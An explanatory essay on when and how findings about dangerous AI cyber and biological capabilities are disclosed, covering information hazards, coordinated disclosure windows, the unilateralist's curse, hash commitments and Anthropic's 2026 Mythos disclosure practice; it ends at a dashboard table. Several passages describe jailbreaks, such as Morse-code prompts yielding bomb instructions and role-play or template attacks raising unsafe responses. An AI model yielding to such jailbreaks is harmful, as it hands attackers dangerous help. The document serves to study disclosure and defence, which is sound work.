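# Disclosing dangerous AI capabilities: why findings are published too early or kept back, and how the law could change that

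## What a dangerous capability is and who can be told about it

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give substantial help with causing serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Someone who discovers one must decide whom to tell, how much and when. The decision is hard because the discovery is often an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. People in software security have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for disclosing AI capabilities comes from that field.

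Many writers say "dual-use capability" instead, because the same ability can also protect people. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) took their definition from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. That definition covered, among others, models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, and models that enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Many of the 66 experts they interviewed thought current definitions were too vague. A company that cannot tell which capabilities count may report everything to avoid a penalty, or hold back because it does not know whether legal protection would cover the report.

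### Cyber and biological capabilities

A cyberattack usually proceeds in stages. The attacker picks a target, looks for a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can use), writes code to exploit it, and then keeps access long enough to steal data or do damage. An AI system with an offensive cyber capability can do some or all of this work with little human help.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence is particularly strong that AI systems can find vulnerabilities. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers. The report, which used evidence from before December 2025, also concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Later results have weakened that conclusion. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI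 systems, built a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences, so we don't yet know how the model would do against a well-guarded company.

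A biological capability consists mostly of knowledge and advice. An AI system can explain published science, help plan an experiment and work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Troubleshooting matters because people normally learn it through long practice in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

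Advice from AI does not provide equipment or regulated materials, and experts disagree about how much the lack of these still holds novices back. However, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Developers cannot simply remove the knowledge, because medicine also depends on it. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that information which helps to create a bioweapon also helps to create a vaccine.

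### How a company learns that a model has one

Most companies look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, including when its safeguards are removed. Testers remove the safeguards because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that, based on its own evaluations, it could not rule out a "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and continued its evaluations before deciding on the final rating.

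"Cannot rule out" is a common phrase in such announcements. A test can demonstrate a capability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users wrote to it in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after its release.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Researchers give one group the AI system and another group only the internet, then compare the results. Law and ethics rule out asking volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers often choose a harmless task that requires similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used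 models that soon became outdated. A more recent study, which used models without the relevant safeguards, found that the AI helped substantially.

Companies also learn from incidents in which someone misuses a system or tries to. Anthropic described several in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning*. In one, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application because the proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic added that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current models.

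### Existence, evidence and method

A finder can disclose three different things:

- the existence of the capability, for example that a certain model can break into industrial control systems without human help;
- the evidence for it, such as test scores, the design of a study or the judgement of experts who examined the output;
- the method that brings the capability out, meaning the exact inputs, tools and settings.

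Song and colleagues argue that a company or country may well want others to know that a new system poses a global risk of misuse, so that everyone can respond. But they say techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

Some publishers already release part of a finding and withhold the rest. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing company Gray Swan publishes a score for each model but not the test questions, mainly to keep them out of training data. In November 2026 it estimated a 6.2% chance that a single attempt would break the biological safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A New York Times article, which The Star carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described how AISI's testers obtained a recipe for a lethal mixture from an AI system, but the article withheld the system's name.

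It is hard to prove that a capability exists without revealing the method, because the most convincing evidence is a procedure that others can repeat. Revealing only that the capability exists also carries risk, because an attacker who knows that something works will spend more effort on it.

### Why a capability is harder to fix than a software flaw

The company that wrote a program can fix a software vulnerability in it by releasing a patch, and users who install the patch no longer have the flaw. So it makes sense to tell that company first and to publish the vulnerability once the patch is ready.

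A dangerous capability is a skill rather than a defect in the model. A model that finds weaknesses in a power company's software is using a skill that programmers also need to repair those weaknesses. The developer can filter requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones, restrict access to vetted users or postpone the release. Anthropic chose to postpone in November 2026. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive said he could extend the delay. All these measures limit use of the capability without removing it. They are weakest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

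Other models may soon have the same capability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model of a given strength keeps falling, which later allows many more developers to match the abilities of today's best models. The pace of progress is hard to predict. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI then exceeded even that pace, as The Decoder reported.

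A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that, as with a software vulnerability, developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Blocking the jailbreak does not remove the ability it exposed, however. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to contact each company separately.

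### Who finds capabilities and who can receive a report

Four kinds of people find dangerous capabilities:

- An employee of the developer, for example on the team that runs its capability evaluations.
- A contracted evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a system under an agreement with its developer. METR, for instance, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. An embedded evaluator is a contracted evaluator who works inside the company with access to internal systems.
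- An outside researcher, who tests a system without a contract with its developer, usually after release.
- A government tester, such as AISI. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

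Each of them could report to several recipients. O'Brien and colleagues describe what governments, developers and other companies could do with a report, and that largely determines how much each recipient needs to know.

| Recipient | What it could do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Strengthen safeguards, restrict access, delay a release | Existence, evidence and method |
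| Affected third parties, such as electricity companies or makers of synthetic DNA | Repair their own systems, screen orders more strictly | Existence, and enough evidence to set priorities |
| Government | Check the finding, warn others, change the rules | Existence and evidence, plus the method if it repeats the test |
| Peer companies | Test their own models for the same ability | Existence and evidence, sometimes the method |
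| The public | Judge the risk and press for action | Existence and a summary of the evidence |

Some laws require developers to tell a government about certain incidents, but for much of what this table covers, the finder or the developer decides who is told. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a fixed rule for who receives what. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would go to government, independent experts and developers that also contribute reports, while details of how a company trains its models would go only to government.

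### Premature publication and suppressed reporting

Premature publication means making a finding, or part of it, public before the people who could fix the problem or prepare for it have had reasonable time to do so. Suppressed reporting occurs when a finding does not reach people who could act on it, or reaches them too late. This can happen even when the finder tells the developer, because if the report stops there, everyone else who needed it remains unprepared.

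In a hypothetical case, a university researcher discovers that a popular AI model, when given a certain series of inputs, can break into the controllers that many water companies use to run their pumps. She has tested this only on her own controller.

Suppose she posts the finding online that evening, including the inputs. The developer blocks the inputs two days later, but by then strangers have copied them and found that they also work on two other companies' models. The water companies learn about the finding from the news.

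Now suppose she submits the finding to the developer's reward programme, which requires her to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer blocks the inputs and pays her. The agreement forbids her to warn the water companies or the other developers. Ten months later, nobody has repaired the controllers, and a competitor's model can break into them without any special inputs.

Both outcomes are bad for the water companies. When she posted the method online, attackers got it before the companies knew that the capability existed. Under the agreement, the companies never found out. A finder can also make both errors at once, by publishing the method without telling anyone who runs a controller. The lack of a trusted way to report can cause either error. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it may lead finders to publish prematurely, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe people who find jailbreaks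 choosing between an indefinite non-disclosure agreement and a post on X.

Finders face different pressures. An employee may fear dismissal, and the finding may contain trade secrets, information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A contracted evaluator has signed an agreement and may hope for another. An outside researcher can win credit by publishing fast, but may have broken the developer's terms of service or an anti-hacking law by testing. A safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects people from penalties if they meet stated conditions, would reduce that last worry. The conditions typically require good-faith research, meaning testing done to improve safety and in a way designed to avoid harm. A government tester that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation needs to keep them willing to take part. The companies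 themselves have competitors, and a written record of a danger could help someone sue them.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software security deals with both errors through coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix or prepare for the problem, then tells the public after an agreed period, called the disclosure window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that this window lasted a few months under older software norms, and that the finder could still privately inform other affected parties during it. A clearinghouse may manage the process by receiving reports, assessing them and passing them to those who need them. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this for software since 1988.

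O'Brien and colleagues would apply the same procedure to AI capabilities, with a clearinghouse ideally inside the US government. In their hypothetical scenario, a developer finds during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and reports this at once. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch weak points in that infrastructure. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Patching protected the targets in this scenario, though the capability itself remained. Defences against a biological threat, such as a new vaccine, may take much longer.

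Deciding when the window should close is also harder. For software, it usually closes when a patch is available. For a capability, the parties need some other marker, such as the day on which new safeguards are in place or the most exposed organisations have been warned. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders keep their lead only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get hold of a system that has it. Publication tells attackers that the capability exists. They can then gain access if a thief copies the model's files or another developer releases an equally strong model, and either could happen before the agreed date.

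## What publication does for attackers and for defenders

Publishing findings about a dangerous capability informs attackers and defenders at the same time. Whether this does more harm than good depends on what each side already knew and how quickly each can use what it learns. Philosophers and economists have studied this trade-off in theory, but most measurements of it come from software security.

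### Ideas, data and attention

The standard account of information hazards comes from Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*. Three of the types he distinguished match what the finder of a dangerous capability could release:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The exact inputs that make an AI system plan a cyberattack belong here.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once someone has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, others are more likely to succeed in building one. An announcement that a model can break into industrial controllers carries this hazard even if it leaves out the method.
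- An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that is already public. An attacker has countless options, and a warning about the most effective one saves him the search.

Publication can draw attackers' attention to information that is already online (an attention hazard), so a finder cannot justify publishing merely by showing that the information is available. Defenders face the same difficulty when they discuss their own weaknesses because, as Bostrom notes, the better they identify the worst ones, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Suppression can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's book *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

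Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause without weighing them against its benefits. He thought that in many cases people should ignore the hazard because the benefits are much larger. So a finder who recognises an information hazard still has to compare the harms with the benefits.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, made this comparison for AI research. They ask how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm and how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. The answer depends on several factors:

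- whether attackers already have the knowledge, or would soon get it without the publication;
- whether attackers and defenders can understand the knowledge and apply it;
- how many more people would start working on a defence after publication;
- whether an effective defence exists;
- how much it costs to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Publication is dangerous mainly because it helps attackers who can follow a published technique but could not have invented it, such as some criminal groups. It makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the technique anyway or who cannot use it. AI systems probably increase the number of attackers it helps, because those who do not understand a technical report can now ask a model to explain it.

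Software vulnerabilities can usually be patched, and a patch costs little to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure often favours defenders in software, but they warn AI researchers against assuming the same for their own field. Some misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, whose weaknesses can't be fixed with a software patch. If a system can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, publishing that fact may make people more careful, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to recognise the fake.

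The contrast with software holds better for biology than for cyberattacks. Someone must manufacture a new vaccine and persuade people to take it, but defenders can patch many of the flaws that an AI system finds.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research papers, which mostly teach readers how to build something, but a report about a dangerous capability describes a system that already exists. An attacker can try the finding the same day if the system is on public sale, but if the developer has not released it, the attacker must steal the system or wait for an equivalent.

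### How fast others catch up

The wait for an open-weight equivalent of the strongest AI models has become short. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated it at around three months on average. Its analysis, *Open-Weight Models Lag State-of-the-Art by Around 3 Months on Average*, compared the dates on which open-weight models and the strongest models of any kind reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

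In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer three months behind the leader would have a model with about 64% of the leader's cyber capability. This is only a rough illustration, because the three-month lag comes from a general index and may be longer for a particular dangerous skill. The lag is also counted from a model's release, so it leaves out any period when a company uses a stronger model internally.

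Fast replication changes part of Shevlane and Dafoe's argument. If attackers will soon have an equally capable model, keeping the capability's existence secret protects people for a few months at most. Defenders can use those months to prepare, but only if someone tells them about the capability. Fast replication is therefore a reason to warn defenders early and privately.

The chance that another developer will train a model with the same ability gives much less support to publishing the method, because attackers may still not know which inputs bring the ability out. It also doesn't make a biological defence any quicker to develop. AI has come to resemble software in how likely attackers are to get the knowledge anyway, but defenders still can't respond in the same ways.

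### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the best length for a disclosure window. A social planner, a hypothetical authority that tries to minimise society's total losses, decides how long to keep a software flaw secret. The vendor, the company that sells the software, then decides when to release a patch.

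Patching a flaw quickly costs the vendor money, while its customers bear much of the damage from attacks, so the vendor tends to patch later than would be best for society. A planner who decides how long the vendor has before the flaw is published can shorten that window to put pressure on the vendor, since publication exposes unpatched customers to more attacks and makes delay more expensive. But if the window is too short, attackers learn about the flaw before anyone has a patch. In some cases, the best policy leads the vendor to release the patch at the same time as the flaw is disclosed.

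Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer window does not always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by turning off the affected feature, the planner should shorten the window further. A similar argument applies to a water company that can disconnect its pump controllers from the internet once it hears of a new AI capability. But users who protect themselves can increase the risk to those who cannot.

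In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how disclosure affects the time vendors take to patch. They used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. This is good evidence that publication puts pressure on companies, but it does not show whether users were safer overall, because attackers read the same announcements.

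In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec security software, including records of when particular files first appeared. They checked whether attackers had used files later recognised as malicious before the flaws those files exploited became public. They identified 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks.

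On average, the attacks went on for 312 days before the flaw became public. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Supporters of secrecy can cite this increase, but supporters of openness can reply that a few attackers had already been exploiting the flaw for ten months while no one else knew about it.

Neither number measures the net effect of disclosure. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the data cannot show what happens when only a researcher knows about a flaw. An increase in attacks also doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in damage, because after disclosure users could often install a patch and antivirus companies knew what to look for.

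*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between vendors, users and a hacker. A vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find flaws that nobody else knows about. If finding them is hard, the update may reveal a flaw he would have missed, which he can then use against anyone who has not installed it.

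AI makes flaws easier to find, which in this model strengthens the case for disclosure. But AI also makes published flaws easier to turn into attacks.

### How AI speeds up the use of published flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a published description helps an AI attacker. The researchers equipped GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with tools and had it try to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded on 87% of them with the public descriptions and 7% without. The test was small, and the difference has probably narrowed since, because newer models are much better at finding flaws for themselves.

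In a larger experiment, reported in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues built an AI system that starts from an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, recreates the vulnerable program and writes a working attack. It succeeded for 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. At this price an attacker can afford to try every new entry in the catalogue, though real targets have defences that a recreated program lacks.

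Some attackers do not need to wait for publication. The security company VulnCheck reported in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers had used nearly 29% of the flaws it recorded as newly exploited in 2025 on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. VulnCheck counts only exploited flaws that someone noticed, and its figures do not show how much of the increase is due to AI. But they do show that longer secrecy would not have stopped attackers from using a substantial share of these flaws.

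For the rest, publication came before the first known attack, so defenders had at least some time to prepare. Cheap AI-written attacks reduce that time. Exposed organisations may no longer have a few weeks to patch after a public announcement, so a finder who wants them to be ready should warn them beforehand. Publishing a jailbreak leaves even less time, because an attacker can copy it straight from the page instead of having to turn a description into working code, as he must with a software flaw.

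### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far assumes that a single finder weighs the evidence and decides whether to publish. But often several people know of the same capability, and any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this makes harmful publication more likely, even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

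One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of an important debate. The governments' restraint could not keep the mechanism secret once one group disagreed.

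Suppose that publishing a certain finding would in fact do more harm than good. Each of n finders wrongly judges publication to be safe with probability p, so each holds back with probability 1 − p. If they judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each finder publishes with probability p = 0.1, the probability that at least one publishes is 10% with one finder, 65% with ten and 88% with 20. The probability rises because more finders could make a mistake, even though each is as careful as before.

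In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, the probability p that a finder publishes depends on how harmful publication would be. Each finder estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if her estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each finder has about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. With four finders, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%.

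Real finders do not judge independently, because they read the same guidance and talk to the same colleagues. If all 20 always reached the same judgement, the probability of publication would fall back to 10%. If they shared one judgement half the time and decided independently the other half, it would be 49%. However, a finder whose judgement is correlated with her colleagues' learns less from asking them for a second opinion, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

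The formula also covers only findings that should stay private. When a finding should be published, additional finders help. If each recognises this with probability 0.9, two of them make publication 99% likely. Consider 100 findings, of which 20 would be harmful to publish. If 20 people independently know about each finding, and each person judges correctly with probability 0.9, practically all of the 80 harmless findings are published, but so are about 18 of the harmful ones. Anyone who looks at the published findings will see mostly good decisions, even though individual caution kept back only about 2 of the 20 harmful findings.

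A rule that everyone must agree before publication produces the opposite error, keeping back findings that ought to be published. If 20 people have to approve such a finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it will be published only 12% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and compare it to the veto in the UN Security Council. A company that requires approval from its lawyers, security staff and several managers before it warns anyone has a milder version of this rule.

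Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who find themselves in this position become less willing to act alone. They describe several ways to follow it:

- Finders can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This is difficult with dangerous capabilities, because sharing the evidence may itself spread the hazard.
- A finder can raise her own standard for publishing, on the assumption that she may be the most optimistic person who knows. In one example, publication should look better than neutral by 0.54 standard deviations when there are two finders, and by a full standard deviation when there are four.
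- Finders can leave the decision to a majority vote or an existing institution, even if they privately disagree with the result.

Whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg are the obvious objection. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, cites this admission to argue that acting alone has usually done good.

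They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that acting alone may have helped in the past because other pressures made people too deferential, but that those pressures have weakened in science, which now rewards whoever publishes first. How far this applies to AI depends on who makes the finding. A researcher competing for credit has little reason to hold back, while an employee bound by a non-disclosure agreement may already be too cautious.

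### What secrecy costs

Defenders who never hear of a finding have no reason to act. A government cannot fund a vaccine against a threat that only one company knows about. Private warnings solve this only for the organisations that receive them, and it is often hard for the finder to list in advance everyone who runs a vulnerable system.

Secrecy also prevents people from checking claims. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that announces a dangerous model without evidence is exaggerating to attract attention, or whether one that declares its model safe has tested it badly. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot review of ten papers found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. One person assessed all the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as about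 28%. Even 28% would be low for a field whose results influence decisions about release.

Withholding findings also makes estimates of risk less reliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that break an attack into stages and estimate the probability of each. Analysts can update these estimates with results from benchmarks, simulated attacks and real incidents. If companies keep those results to themselves, analysts have to rely more on expert opinion, which is hard to calibrate.

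The people who decide what stays secret may benefit from secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that this influences what they consider dangerous to publish. Scientists have the opposite bias and tend to think their field deserves support. Bostrom suggests that if society decides to restrict some kinds of research, less prejudiced outsiders should take part in the decision.

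### Partial release

A publisher can reduce both kinds of harm by releasing only part of a finding or by giving some readers more detail than others. A disclosure ladder arranges these options in levels. Navaie proposes a four-level ladder and a procedure for deciding whether a result is an information hazard. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, also call for tiered disclosure, combined with independent evaluation.

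*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by researchers at MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. They put 264 prompts to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The difference of 7.57 percentage points is the "resilience gap", which measures how much a system's safety declines under attack.

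They published the scores, the selection process and the scoring rules. They withheld the exact attack prompts, the reusable templates, the code and the detailed settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the withheld material under controlled conditions.

In the published results, three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations: the systems may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or the AI models that judged the responses may have made errors. Readers cannot choose between these explanations from the scores alone, and would be in a much better position to do so if they could read the prompts and responses.

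The table applies the same reasoning to each level of detail.

| What the publisher releases | What a reader can verify | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the capability exists | Who made the claim, and when | The knowledge that it is worth trying |
| Aggregate scores | Whether the scores are consistent with each other and with other testers' results | An idea of which systems and techniques are most promising |
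| The design of the test, without the working inputs | Whether the test could support the claim, and whether a similar test gives similar results | Some guidance on how to search |
| All the evidence, but only to approved reviewers | The reviewers can check the result, and everyone else can read their verdict | Nothing, unless a reviewer leaks it |
| The full method | Whether the result holds, by repeating the test | A working procedure |

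A publisher who withholds the evidence can still prove later that she had it when she announced her finding. She computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and publishes it with the announcement. When she releases the file, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that she has not changed it. A matching hash does not show that her claim is correct.

Even aggregate results can help attackers. Maple and colleagues report that the most successful jailbreaks included role-play, templates, and requests wrapped in a structured format. They did not release the prompts, and all the techniques were already known. But an attacker who reads the results knows which techniques to try first, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

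## How AI companies release or hold back findings on cyberattack capability

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own, but both withheld part of what they knew. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards within a month of its first warning. Anthropic's case is better documented because the company publishes running totals of the flaws it reports.

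### The leak of March 2026

The public heard about Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic had planned. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store with close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic closed the store to the public, confirmed that it was testing the model, and blamed "human error" in the set-up of its publishing software, which made files public by default.

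In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. It warned that similar models would soon exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to give defenders early access. The leak therefore revealed the capability and how seriously Anthropic took it twelve days before the official announcement. Closing the store could not reverse this, because what appeared to be two versions of the draft were circulating online by the next day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

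The damage was probably small, because Anthropic was about to announce most of this and outsiders still could not use the model. A similar mistake with Anthropic's list of unpatched flaws would have been much worse.

### What Anthropic announced and what it withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its researchers described their tests of the model the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

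In one test, the researchers gave the model a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already patched. The model produced 181 working attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The target was a simplified copy of part of the browser, without some of the real browser's protections, so the result overstates the danger to an ordinary Firefox user.

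Anthropic withheld general access to the model and the details of nearly all the flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that publishing the details would have been irresponsible because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. That percentage refers to potential flaws, most of which no human had checked.

Anthropic gave early access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

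Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models before long, perhaps without safeguards. It wanted the maintainers of widely used software to fix it first, and it wanted time to develop better safeguards of its own. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

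The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Those who already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for verified security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

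### How a hash proves what a finder knew

Anthropic published hashes of its files on the unpatched flaws and attacks mentioned in its technical post, to show that it really had found the flaws it would not describe. The hash function turns a file of any length into a string of 56 characters, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string. Anthropic promised to release each file once the disclosure process for that flaw ends, so that anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published string.

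This works because nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string, or make a second file that produces the same string. The contents must also be hard to guess. If the file held only the name of a program, an attacker could hash the names of popular programs until one matched. A finder can prevent this by adding random characters to the file.

Until the file is public, outsiders cannot check whether it describes a real flaw, how serious the flaw is or which program contains it. Carlini and colleagues admit that their files could be empty. Even a later match does not show that the AI model found the flaw without human help.

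A finder could also publish hashes of many doubtful claims and later reveal only the ones that turned out to be correct. To guard against this, Anthropic keeps a public ledger in which withdrawn entries remain visible. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. An entry contains a hash and a date until Anthropic contacts the maintainer (the person or group responsible for the program). Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has sent the report, and the program's name once the disclosure window closes.

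The dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that they may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Someone who wants to prove when a hash first appeared should therefore use a copy of the page an independent archive saved at the time.

### The disclosure policy

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a disclosure window that normally ends 90 days after Anthropic reports a vulnerability to the maintainer. If the maintainer releases a patch sooner, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the patch.

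Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on 1 June. If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 June, Anthropic publishes the full details around 4 August. If no patch appears, the disclosure deadline is 30 August. A patch that arrives just before the deadline can delay the full details until about 135 days after the report.

The policy has several exceptions:

- A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
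- If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or another protective measure within seven days, and may allow seven more.
- If the maintainer does not answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator. It still publishes when the window closes.
- If the same kind of flaw affects many projects, Anthropic tries to warn all of them before publishing.
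- Anthropic can change a deadline in exceptional circumstances, for instance when a flaw is unusually hard to fix.

The 45-day delay protects users less than it used to. Patches to open-source software are public, so an attacker can study one to find the flaw it fixes. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did it faster and without human help. They advise users to install security updates sooner and software makers to release them more quickly.

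### When windows close before patches arrive

Anthropic's public dashboard shows how far its open-source findings had progressed by 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

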